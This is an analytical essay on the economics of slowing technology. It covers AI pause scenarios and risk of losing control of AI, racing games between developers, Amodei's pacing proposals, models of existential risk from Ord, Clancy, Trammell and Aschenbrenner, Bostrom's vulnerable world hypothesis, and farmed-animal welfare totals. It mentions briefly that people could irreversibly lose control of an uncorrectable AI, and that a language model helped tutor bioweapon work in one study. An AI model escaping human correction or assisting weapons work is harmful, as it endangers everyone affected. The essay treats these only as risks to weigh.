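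The scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, begins when AI can do all software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, meaning that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Part of the danger is state risk, which comes from running a model of a given ability and lasts longer under a slowdown. The rest is transition risk, which comes from each advance to a stronger model.

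Gan first works out the least that safety research would have to achieve:

1. Without any safety research, running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times.
2. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole job takes about 17.2 months.
3. The company has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 months of permitted delay.
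4. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes (17.2 / 30), no policy can keep both promises.

A company that spent everything on safety would never build the AI, so in practice safety research has to be more productive than it would need to be in that case. Gan proposes that the company do only safety research for a year, then follow its original development plan. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the plan needs only an eighth of the company's computers instead of half, leaving the rest for more safety research. This succeeds if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work.

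At 69 percent, the proposal leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the original scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value in the first two. If the inputs are right, that loss is small compared with the reduction in risk. Even if AI services were worth as much to people as everything else in their lives, the loss would be 0.65 years of present welfare. Cutting the risk by 67 percentage points would save people now alive an expected 27 of their remaining 40 years.

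The ceiling provides less protection than it seems to. It allows about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe per month for three companies combined, and if the danger stayed at that level for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77 percent. The 8 percent figure is much lower because the year of safety research keeps the danger below the ceiling until the very end.

Gan's estimate of research productivity also comes from a guess that strict risk assessments would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats this as the effect of a one-year pause, which implies that safety research removes about 64 percent of the later risk in a year. That rate would fall between the bottom two rows of the earlier table. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and the ceiling stayed the same, research would need to be only about a fifth as productive as Gan assumes to meet the minimum.

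Growing computing power makes Gan's year of safety research possible, but Bostrom also lists it among the ways a pause could backfire. When a pause ends, developers could use all the chips built in the meantime and advance faster than they would have without the pause. Gan's company avoids this only because it sticks to the old schedule. To prevent it across the industry, a regulator would have to keep limiting how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable, after they had already waited a year to use it.

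### When a rival won't wait

The rival in Gan's scenario never reacts, but in racing models it makes its own choices. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), two players compete to launch general AI first. The winner takes nearly everything, but both suffer if the AI causes a catastrophe.

Suppose the prize for launching first is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth −1,000 to each player, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent whoever launches. Launching first has an expected value of −120 (80 percent of 100, minus 20 percent of 1,000). Letting the rival launch first has an expected value of −200, because the player faces the same danger with no chance of the prize. Each player therefore prefers to launch first, even though both expect to lose.

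The advantage of going first is 80, even if a catastrophe meant a loss of a million, because that loss appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which rational players launch despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

The result depends on each player expecting the other to launch anyway. If the rival reliably held back, launching would still be worth −120 but holding back would be worth zero, so neither would want to launch. Tan describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the expected loss from the risk exceeds the advantage of going first. The example meets that condition, with an expected loss of 200 and an advantage of 80. Tan replies that the model describes the choice before a race begins, and that once the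 race is under way each side assumes the other will accelerate. The same players with the same fears could therefore end up either racing or holding back, and inspections that show each side the other has stopped might matter more than further warnings about extinction.

Tan suggests two other remedies. The first is to make the winner share the prize equally, which would remove the advantage of going first. The second is to make whoever launches legally liable for the damage to both players. No court would exist to collect after an extinction, but Tan answers that developers can't know in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so liability for survivable failures would discourage both kinds. That may work on a private company with a lot to lose, but it is unclear which court would impose liability on a government.

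Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. Amodei's call for slower development after the Hugging Face break-in is some evidence against this, though it is unclear how much a company will actually give up to slow down.

### What the pacing proposals would achieve

Amodei's first essay on pacing, from September 2026, proposed a three-step plan. AI companies would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, democratic governments and the industry would jointly control the pace of development, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

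The second essay, published on November 30, proposed legislation and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. He calls six weeks "very substantial", since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

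The AI Futures Project estimated how much this would slow the arrival of dangerous AI, along with the effect of a waiting period. Under a waiting period, a company could not use a new and significantly more capable model for AI research until a set time had passed. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days by law, and Anthropic is trying 14. Lifland gives these median estimates, which are highly uncertain:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
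|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up as AI takes over its own development | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period for every improvement, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, and 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

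A six-week delay amounts to a net delay of only two or three days because Anthropic's other research and work at other companies continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to one AI model after another and slows the use of each to build the next.

If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, the world would be safer even if dangerous AI arrived no later. A company that has stopped once may also find it easier to stop again. But two or three days are far too few for alignment research that might take years.

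The AI Futures Project would go much further. It wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. This conflicts with Bostrom's advice to hurry now and pause later. Bostrom expects the most useful safety research to happen once general AI exists, but the AI Futures Project doubts that a year or two of work, even with AI's help, would be enough to make superintelligence safe.

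Both plans need more time than US companies' lead over China allows. Amodei says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and Bostrom's brief pause lasts 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20 percent. If one company paused alone, an American competitor could overtake it within a few months. Even if every American company paused together, their lead would run out 4 to 10 months before the pause ended, unless China also agreed to wait.

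## Whether faster progress brings humanity's end closer

The trade-off in delaying AI also applies to technology as a whole. If technology advances more slowly, people wait longer for cures and spend more years under the threat of nuclear war, but the next dangerous invention also arrives later. Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that the usual case for faster progress leaves out its effect on when dangerous inventions arrive. Historians have shown that science and growth made lives longer and richer, but nobody can tell from their evidence whether progress also brings humanity's end closer.

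### Skipping a year

Ord imagines a burst of progress that permanently puts science, the economy, institutions, moral norms and everything else a year ahead, so people skip a year of present conditions. If life keeps improving, every later year is better than it would have been.

Humanity will not last forever, though, so total welfare also depends on what happens at the end. Suppose humanity has five years left, with yearly welfare of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, which adds up to 60. Advancing progress by a year removes the year worth 10.

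- If something outside human control sets the end date, such as an asteroid, people gain an extra final year worth 15. The total rises to 65.
- If progress itself causes the end, perhaps through a weapon that soon destroys whoever invents it, the end also comes a year sooner. Nothing replaces the lost year, and the total falls to 50.

Ord compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

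Advancing progress therefore gains 5 if the end date is fixed and loses 10 if it moves closer, so the expected benefit is positive only if a fixed end is more than two-thirds likely. That threshold is the welfare of the skipped year divided by the welfare of the extra final year (10/15). If the final years are ten times as good as the present, the threshold drops to 10 percent, which Ord considers a promising way to defend the case for progress. This defense works only if life can get that much better. In Jones's model with γ = 2, even unlimited wealth makes a year of average American life only a sixth better, so the threshold would be 86 percent.

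It is hard to say which kind of end is more likely. Progress could hasten an end through nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow decay of institutions. It would not hasten natural disasters, but these are rare. Ord cites fossil evidence that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 1,000 per century. So a natural end is likely only if people first survive their own inventions. The low natural risk also limits how much progress could lengthen the future by protecting people from asteroids and volcanoes.

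Ord writes, "I am not arguing that advancing progress is a bad thing." He compares progress with the same progress happening a year earlier, which leaves open whether progress is better than stagnation. It could be better even if it eventually destroys humanity. For example, five years whose value rises from 10 to 14 are better than five years that stay at 10.

Economists could miss the problem because many of their models have no final year. In those models, each generation can take its benefits from the next one forever, which reminds Ord of a Ponzi scheme. Discounting also hides the problem, because it gives almost no weight to a year lost centuries from now. Faster progress then looks worthwhile even if it is certain to bring the end closer. Ord finds this a troubling reason to support progress, because it depends on caring very little about the people who would lose out.

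### A year of science against a year of danger

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) quantifies one such danger. Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the foundation Open Philanthropy, considers a "time of perils" that begins when science enables small groups to engineer deadly viruses. Forecasts suggest it could begin around 2038. His model compares the value of an extra year of science with the value of delaying the perils by a year. Delay is valuable because humanity might never have to go through them, for example if AI produces good defenses first.

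The simplest version concerns a parent whose child will be born just as the perils begin:

1. A year of science eventually raises incomes by 0.25 percent. With log utility, and a year of healthy life worth 2 units, that improves a life by 0.125 percent.
2. The same year of science adds about 69 days to a life of 73 years, an improvement of 0.26 percent.
3. These benefits take decades to spread, so only the grandchild receives them. The total is about 0.39 percent of one life.
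4. If the perils start a year earlier, the child faces one more year of extra risk. The child's death would also mean that the grandchild is never born, so two lives are at stake.
5. Science is therefore worthwhile if the extra yearly risk of death is less than half of 0.39 percent, or about 0.2 percent.

The break-even range was 0.2 to 0.5 percent in the first version of the report, from 2023, and about 0.12 to 0.15 percent in the fuller models of the 2024 version. To estimate the actual danger, Clancy uses forecasts from up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

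| Extra danger once the perils begin | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of death for each person | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| How often a pandemic as deadly as Covid in 2021 would cause as many deaths | Every 48 years | Every 2.5 years |
| Yearly risk of human extinction | 0.0002% | 0.0228% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of death is about 20 times the superforecasters', but still only about a quarter of a break-even level of 0.15 percent. If engineered pandemics could kill many people but never end civilization, the benefits of science would clearly be larger.

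Including the risk of extinction changes this conclusion. The experts' estimate of the yearly risk was about 140 times as high as the superforecasters', before rounding. The 2023 version found that, with the experts' estimate, faster science was harmful if the future was worth more than 400 years of present welfare. In the 2024 version, that threshold was 100 years. With the superforecasters' estimate, it would be at least 140 times as high, or 14,000 years. So someone who values the future at 10,000 years of present welfare should want faster science if the superforecasters are right and slower science if the experts are.

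Clancy sides with the superforecasters and thinks faster science is very unlikely to be bad on balance. This is partly because dangerous biology may arrive whatever happens to universities and public research, for instance through AI companies, and partly because better science may lead to countermeasures sooner. In Clancy's preferred 2024 model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Clancy still considers the danger serious enough to justify separate work on reducing it.

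The argument that the danger is coming anyway is a good one, because if it is true, slowing science gives up cures without reducing the danger. The case for preferring the lower forecasts is weaker. Both groups made their forecasts in 2022, and in 2023 researchers showed that a language model could tutor someone trying to make a biological weapon. That study is weak evidence because it did not compare the model with an ordinary web search, but it does suggest a higher risk.

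### The dispute over discounting

Clancy reduces the weight of later years by 2 percent a year to reflect the yearly chance that the world changes so much that past trends no longer predict the effects of science, not because future people matter less. Transformative AI accounts for 1.6 percentage points of this rate, a break in economic trends for 0.3, and extinction from other causes for about 0.1. The basic model assumes that an extra year of science today makes no difference after such a change.

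Critics answered that at a 2 percent discount rate, a civilization 10,000 years from now counts for practically nothing. They argued that, by the same reasoning, people in 8000 BC should have accepted the loss of everyone alive today in exchange for one slightly better meal. Defenders replied that nobody in 8000 BC could have made that trade, and that it is sensible to ignore effects too distant to predict.

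But uncertainty about the future doesn't keep growing at the same rate. We know about as little about the year 1,000,000 as about the year 1,000,010. The distant future is also generally hard to predict, but extinction's main effect on it is easy to foresee, because there will be no people. One suggested compromise is a discount rate that starts at 1 percent and falls to 0.1 percent after a few years and to 0.01 percent after a few centuries.

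For deaths short of extinction, caring more about later generations strengthens the case for science, because its benefits last while the delay removes only one year of danger. If the parent in the example also cares about great-grandchildren, the break-even risk rises from about 0.19 to 0.26 percent, and with an endless line of descendants it approaches 0.39 percent.

For extinction, the effect is the opposite. At a constant discount rate of 2 percent, an endless future at today's level of welfare is worth 50 years, which is below both of Clancy's thresholds, so faster science is worthwhile even on the experts' numbers. At 1 percent the future is worth 100 years, and at 0.1 percent it is worth 1,000, which is above both thresholds. The choice of discount rate can therefore determine whether faster science is worthwhile, even if the evidence about viruses stays the same.

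### Why speed could make humanity safer

In both Ord's second case and Clancy's basic model, advancing progress by a year also brings the danger a year closer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster progress can also shorten the period of danger. They start with state risk, which builds up over time. If the yearly danger depends on which technologies exist, faster progress means less time at each dangerous stage.

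In a hypothetical example, humanity has to pass through three stages of technology before it is safe, with yearly risks of catastrophe of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 percent. If each stage lasts 50 years, the chance of getting through all three is 78 percent. At twice the speed, it is 88 percent. A world that stops at the first stage avoids the most dangerous one but faces a 0.1 percent risk every year forever. Its chance of survival stays above 78 percent for almost 250 years, but drops to 37 percent after a thousand years and keeps falling.

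This changes Ord's calculation. Skipping a year still loses that year's welfare, but it also avoids that year's danger. If the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, skipping a year gains 0.1 percent of the value of everything that comes later. That is worthwhile if the later future is worth more than 1,000 years of present welfare. With a future of 10,000 years, skipping one year gains about ten. Ord mentions this possibility in a note, alongside the two main cases.

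If technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed of progress, so acceleration can't make it more likely. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that in some of these cases faster growth can lower humanity's life expectancy, because a world that stagnated at an early, fairly safe stage might have lasted much longer.

### How growth pays for safety

The second part of their argument is a reason to expect the danger to fall. As in Jones's models, life gains value relative to consumption as people get richer, so they should give up a growing share of what they could consume for safety. There is some evidence that this happens. Clancy cites findings that health has taken a rising share of research spending and that the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970.

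In the model, the yearly danger is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people actually take, and δ̄ sets the overall scale of the danger. The exponent α measures how much danger new technology adds, and β measures how much consuming less reduces it. At first people are too poor to sacrifice anything, so x stays at 1 and danger rises with technology. Later they give up some consumption, so x falls and danger falls with it. This produces an "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after a similar pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

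The curve falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting survival only if two conditions hold:

- β must be larger than α. This means that if people kept their living standards fixed and spent all the gains from new technology on safety, the danger would fall.
- γ, the number that measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, must be above 1. If it is 1 or less, people keep wanting more consumption badly enough that catastrophe becomes certain in the long run.

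The second condition probably holds, since economists usually put γ above 1. But the danger eventually falls only slowly, by about 0.4 percent a year if γ is 1.5, α is 1, β is 2 and growth is 2 percent. At that rate, it takes more than 170 years to halve.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use these values in a simulation that puts today's risk at 0.1 percent a year. The risk keeps rising for about another 25 years and then falls, which leaves humanity with a 65 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe of its own making. Suddenly jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, making the future about 1.1 percent more valuable. If the future lasts 10,000 years, that gain is worth 110 years of present welfare, compared with the ten years skipped.

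### When inventing is itself dangerous

Transition risks come from developing a technology rather than from living with it. How speed affects them depends on how danger grows with the pace of invention. If doubling the pace doubles the yearly danger, people face twice the danger for half as long, so the total risk doesn't change. If doubling the pace quadruples the yearly danger, perhaps because people have too little time to check results, the total risk doubles.

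The total risk then has two parts that move in opposite directions. In the following example, existing technologies would add 10 percentage points of cumulative risk at today's pace of progress, and developing new ones would add 5.

| Pace of progress, compared with today | Risk from existing technology | Risk from developing new technology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 20 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| The same | 10 | 5 | 15 |
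| 1.4 times | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Twice | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Four times | 2.5 | 20 | 22.5 |

The safest pace here is somewhat faster than today's, but going four times as fast as today is as bad as going half as fast. In the abstract of their paper's December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the safest growth rate as "typically positive" and say it "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

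2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, goes further and concludes that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". The paper doesn't support that. If the existing danger is small and hurried invention is risky, the safest pace could be well below today's. If all the danger comes from developing new technology, the safest choice is to stop developing it completely, as the 2024 version of the paper acknowledges.

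Good policy can make faster progress safer even when it comes to transition risks. When many dangerous experiments happen at once, people have more reason to take precautions, and one precaution may cover all the experiments. Monitoring sewage for new viruses, for example, protects against every laboratory in a city, whereas each laboratory has to buy its own safety equipment. With the values in the simulation, policy makes acceleration helpful instead of harmful even if doubling the pace of progress makes the yearly danger 16 times as high. But this applies only after society has begun to give up consumption for safety, which in the simulation is still about 25 years away. Until then, acceleration lowers transition risk only if doubling the pace less than doubles the yearly danger.

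### Where the case for speed breaks down

The argument depends on protection speeding up along with danger. Some protection may improve at its own pace, as people build trust between countries or learn to run new institutions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which yearly danger is the level of technology multiplied by people's exposure to it, and exposure falls with the square of time no matter what anyone invents. If technology grows like the square root of time, the total danger is finite and humanity may survive. If technology grows like time to the power of 1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Koh and Sanguanmoo also point out that scaling up a technology slowly gives people time to write laws and develop remedies such as vaccines.

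Richer societies also have to act on their greater willingness to pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner warn that a failure to coordinate could prevent this. So could an AI that people could not correct. The Australian Treasury lecture gives a reason to expect too little investment in safety even without AI. A company profits from a powerful new technology, but much of the benefit from better protection goes to rivals, other countries and people not yet born. If safety spending falls far enough below the best level, faster growth can increase the total risk.

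How humanity should act also depends on where it is on the curve. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion of the paper, includes the objection that the danger may be low now and extremely high at the peak ahead, for instance because of general AI. If the middle stage in the earlier example carried a yearly risk of 3 percent instead of 0.3, the chance of getting through all three stages would be 20 percent at the ordinary pace and 45 percent at double speed. Stopping at the first stage would still give a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, which is better than carrying on at the ordinary pace, but almost no chance of lasting ten thousand years.

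People who want the longest possible future would therefore have to risk the dangerous stage at some point. But they could first spend a few decades preparing for it. Each decade at the first stage takes away about 1 percent of the future, so waiting would be worthwhile if the preparations raised the chance of getting through from 20 to 21 percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a good reason to doubt that slower progress is always safer. In their model, growth helps partly because it leads people to regulate dangerous technologies strictly sooner, so they are not arguing against regulation. They also have not shown that the world should speed up now, since that depends on how well governments respond to danger.

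### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers a danger that ordinary growth might not fix. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray ones bring both benefit and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, but Bostrom thinks this may be luck. Atomic bombs require enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. If anyone could have built a bomb at home from common materials, a handful of murderous people in each country could have destroyed its cities.

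According to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, police can't reliably stop every attack in advance, no authority can reliably make countries cooperate, and some people want to cause destruction. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

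If each major invention had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a black ball, the chance of at least one in a thousand inventions would be 63 percent, whether they took a century or a millennium. Faster progress would leave less time to prepare between inventions. It may also be impossible to choose only the beneficial inventions. In a 1955 article that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate for long, and that secrecy works for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that even a few years could be valuable if transformative AI is near.

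Bostrom therefore examines two drastic remedies: policing good enough to prevent almost any attack, which might require watching everyone constantly, and a global authority strong enough to make every country cooperate. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about the economics of progress, objects in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022) that such a government would itself be an existential danger. States built the nuclear arsenals and ran the largest biological weapons programs, and a world state that turned tyrannical would have no rivals to stop it. Tabarrok also objects to Bostrom's urn metaphor, because an invention's danger depends on what people have already invented. An engineered virus is much less dangerous in a world that can design a vaccine in days and filter the air in every building.

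The point about earlier inventions works well for viruses but less well for bombs, since eight decades after the first nuclear attack, no city has a reliable defense against one. The point about tyranny is a strong objection to Bostrom's remedies. If a world government cut the risk of devastation from 10 to 4 percent a century but had a 6 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, it would make humanity no safer. But this doesn't show that the hypothesis is false, because there could be a black ball in the urn even if the only government able to guard against it would be too dangerous to create.

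## Technology's record once animals and hidden harms are counted

People who expect technology to improve the future usually point to what it has already done. Around 1800, global life expectancy was about 30 years, and roughly four children in ten died before age five. Life expectancy is now about 73, and fewer than one child in 25 dies that young. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, the World Bank's current line for extreme poverty, compared with about four in ten in 1990.

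People live longer in large part because of technology. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes explained at most a quarter of the gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Much of the rest came from ways of fighting disease that even poor countries could afford, such as vaccines, antibiotics and spraying against mosquitoes. The World Health Organization credits vaccines with 40 percent of the worldwide fall in infant mortality over the past 50 years.

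Credit for the fall in poverty is harder to divide between technology and policy. China accounts for a large part of the fall, and its growth sped up after the government began letting farmers and firms trade more freely in the late 1970s. Much of the fertilizer technology and machinery they used already existed elsewhere. The reforms helped this technology spread faster and would have achieved much less without it.

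These figures count only people. They also miss any harm that doesn't show up in death rates or incomes.

### Adding farmed animals

In 2023 the researcher Kyle Fish added the most common farmed animals to the record. Fish's tentative conclusion was that total welfare may be negative and falling, because suffering on farms has grown faster than human welfare. For each species, Fish multiplied three numbers:

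total welfare = population × welfare range × position in the range

Population is the number alive at any one time. The welfare range is the distance between the best and worst an animal can feel, with the human range set at 1. Position runs from −1, the worst possible state for a species, to 1, the best. Fish assigned people a position of 0.4 in 1961 and 0.6 in 2021, and did not change the position of any other species over that period.

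| Species | Welfare range | Position | Welfare of one individual | Number that would cancel one person's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – |
| Pigs | 0.515 | −0.4 | −0.21 | 3 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | −0.5 | −0.17 | 3.6 |
| Cattle | 0.332 | −0.2 | −0.07 | 9 |
| Carp | 0.089 | −0.44 | −0.04 | 15 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | −0.44 | −0.02 | 24 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | −0.4 | −0.01 | 48 |

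Chickens matter most because there are so many of them. Fish counts about four for every person, so they contribute 4 × 0.332 × −0.5, or −0.66 per person, which slightly outweighs the person's +0.6. In 1961 there were at most four chickens for every three people, and they contributed about −0.22 per person, against the person's +0.4. Fish uses the same −0.5 for both years, so the chickens' contribution changes only because there are more of them per person. Fish thinks the real trend is probably worse, because crowding has increased.

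If a chicken's welfare range is below 0.30, the combined total for people and chickens is positive, but adding fish and shrimp lowers it again. In Fish's figures, population multiplied by welfare range adds up to more than twice as much for farmed animals as for humans. With the positions in the table, this gives a total of about −0.9 per person. All the animals' welfare ranges would have to be about a third lower for the total to reach zero.

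The number of chickens is uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *Factory farming* gives 24 billion alive at any one time, or about three per person. With that figure, the chickens' contribution shrinks to −0.50, and people and chickens together total +0.10. The total is still slightly negative when fish, shrimp and other animals are included.

The change in welfare since 1961 is a better measure of progress than its present level. If one unit is a year of life at the top of the human welfare range, annual human welfare was about 3.5 billion units higher in 2021 than in 1961, because the population grew from 3.1 to 7.9 billion and life improved. Chickens' annual suffering grew by about 4.6 billion units if there are now four chickens per person, but by about 3.3 billion if there are 24 billion chickens. So even someone who accepts all of Fish's other numbers needs an accurate count of the world's chickens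 to know whether the combined welfare of the two species rose or fell.

### How much a chicken can feel

The figure of 0.332 comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organization that estimated welfare ranges for 11 farmed species. Its researchers assumed that pleasure and pain help animals recognize what matters, make choices and learn. They then searched the literature for about 100 traits connected with those abilities, such as whether an animal can drop a habit that no longer earns a reward. They also adjusted for how likely each species is to be conscious. According to *Is RP’s Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, the results are close to the share of the traits an animal has, multiplied by its probability of being conscious. An animal with 40 percent of the traits and an 80 percent chance of being conscious would get about 0.32.

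So the number is mostly a tally of abilities, and nobody has measured how those abilities relate to the intensity of pain. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, objects that the tally counts both shrimp and bonobos as "social", although bonobos have far more complex social lives. A list of 5,000 traits might also favor clever animals much more than the main model's list, which Brobin says has 48. Bob Fischer, the philosopher who led the project, replied that these were toy models and deserved low confidence. But he added that the errors run in both directions, since little-studied species such as fish would probably score higher if scientists knew more about them. He also thinks the alternatives deserve just as little confidence.

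The 0.332 figure compares how intensely a chicken and a person can feel at a given moment. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. Comparing whole lives would also require accounting for lifespan, and most chickens live only a small fraction of a human lifetime. Fish's calculation avoids that problem by counting the animals alive at any one time.

Rethink Priorities' own range for chickens runs from 0.002 to 0.869, which leaves room for almost any conclusion:

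| Welfare range of a chicken | People and chickens together, with four chickens per person | With three per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (low estimate) | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| 0.11 (if welfare is more than pleasure and pain) | +0.38 | +0.43 |
| 0.332 (median used by Fish) | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| 0.40 (mean in the 2024 revision) | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.869 (high estimate) | −1.14 | −0.70 |

The second row gives the result without assuming hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly. If friendship, knowledge and achievement also count for their own sake, people have more to gain and lose than chickens do. Rethink Priorities thinks counting these goods might reduce the animal figures by about two-thirds. A reduction of that size would matter little to a charity choosing between projects whose benefits differ a thousandfold, but it makes Fish's total positive, even with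 all the other animals included.

The fourth row uses the latest revision, from Fischer's 2024 book *Weighing Animal Welfare*. The book lowered the figure for pigs to 0.44, raised the one for chickens, and raised those for carp and shrimp by much more. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer says the basic method stayed the same and stands by the claim that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than ours. The revision strengthens Fish's conclusion but doesn't independently confirm it, because it uses the same method.

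A very different method is to count neurons. A chicken has about 200 million and a person more than 80 billion, which would give a chicken a range of about 0.0025. The philosopher William MacAskill used neurons as a rough guide and found that humanity outweighs all farmed animals by about 30 to 1. On that basis, the total is negative only if the animals' suffering is at least 40 times as intense as average human happiness. Brobin is skeptical of this method too, since many neurons may have nothing to do with feeling.

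### Whose intuitions to trust

The programmer Jeff Kaufman replied to Fish that most people would rather give one person an extra year of good life than give it to four chickens or 33 shrimp. He pointed out that with more conventional weights, total welfare would be positive and rising. He expanded on this in *Weighing Animal Worth*, arguing that the people who spend years studying animals' moral weight are mostly people who already cared about animals, and that their many small judgments could all lean the same way. He would like a group of skeptics to produce its own estimates and then work through the differences with Rethink Priorities.

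Defenders answer that everyone else is biased too, because nearly everyone eats meat. One of Rethink Priorities' leaders reported at first valuing a year of human life as much as about 300 years of a chicken's life, then lowering that to about 3 years after reading the research. Kaufman may also be wrong about what people think. In a survey of Belgian adults, most said that a bird's welfare range equals a human's and that a chicken raised for meat has a life worse than no life at all.

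People's shopping suggests something else, though a person can believe that chickens suffer terribly and still buy them. Kaufman's proposal seems the best next step, and until somebody carries it out, the welfare range will remain the least reliable number in the calculation.

The placement of the average chicken at −0.5 isn't much firmer. Fischer's *Beyond ordinal scales* explains that the standard ways of assessing animal welfare rank conditions from better to worse without measuring how much worse. If the average chicken were at −0.45 instead, four of them would no longer outweigh a person. Rethink Priorities' *Valuing Impacts Across Species* still lists as an open question whether farm animals' lives are bad on balance. The evidence about particular injuries is better. For Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework*, three animal welfare scientists repeated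 four estimates of how long farmed chickens spend in pain and how severe it is, and found that the original estimates were consistently too low.

Wild animals vastly outnumber people and livestock, so counting them could change the answer. When farmers replace a forest with soybeans, they eliminate countless insects and small animals. If those animals' lives were mostly good, the loss adds to the case against progress. If most of them starved or were eaten soon after birth, clearing the forest may have prevented more suffering than it caused. Fish left wild animals out of the analysis and acknowledged that including them could reverse the result.

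Fish used single estimates throughout and expected the full range of uncertainty to be wide. With inputs this rough, the calculation can't establish that total welfare is negative. But it gives reason to doubt that progress is an obvious success, because the total is positive only if animals feel much less than these estimates suggest or life on a factory farm is better than it looks.

The doubt also affects the break-even risk, since the formula assumes that the future without AI has positive value. If total welfare is negative today, that assumption holds only if the future will be better. Fish rejected the inference that human extinction would be good, partly because the analysis is so uncertain. Fish worries more about lock-in, the risk that powerful technology will make present practices permanent.

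AI might reduce or increase the suffering of farmed animals. It could help researchers develop cheaper substitutes for meat and help cameras spot sick birds sooner. But the same cameras could let one worker manage a larger flock. If cheaper production led people to raise 20 percent more chickens, each bird's welfare would have to improve from −0.50 to about −0.42 to keep total suffering from growing. Fish adds that an AI trained on human behavior could learn to neglect other beings as people do, and would then count as perfectly aligned with human values.

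### Harms passed on to others

The Consilience Project, which publishes essays on risks to civilization, argues in *Development in Progress* (2024) that the usual story of progress includes what an invention was meant to do but omits the harm it does to other people, other species and later generations. Its examples include asbestos, which it says still causes about 255,000 deaths a year, and the pregnancy drug thalidomide. The essay argues that a change should be called "progress" only if its makers have identified and dealt with its side effects as far as they reasonably can.

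The essay attributes pollution to competition, because a company that pays to prevent it has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and so loses customers. Laws are supposed to correct this, but companies lobby against them, and new products spread faster than regulators can study them. Safety limits also usually cover one chemical at a time, even though people absorb hundreds at once.

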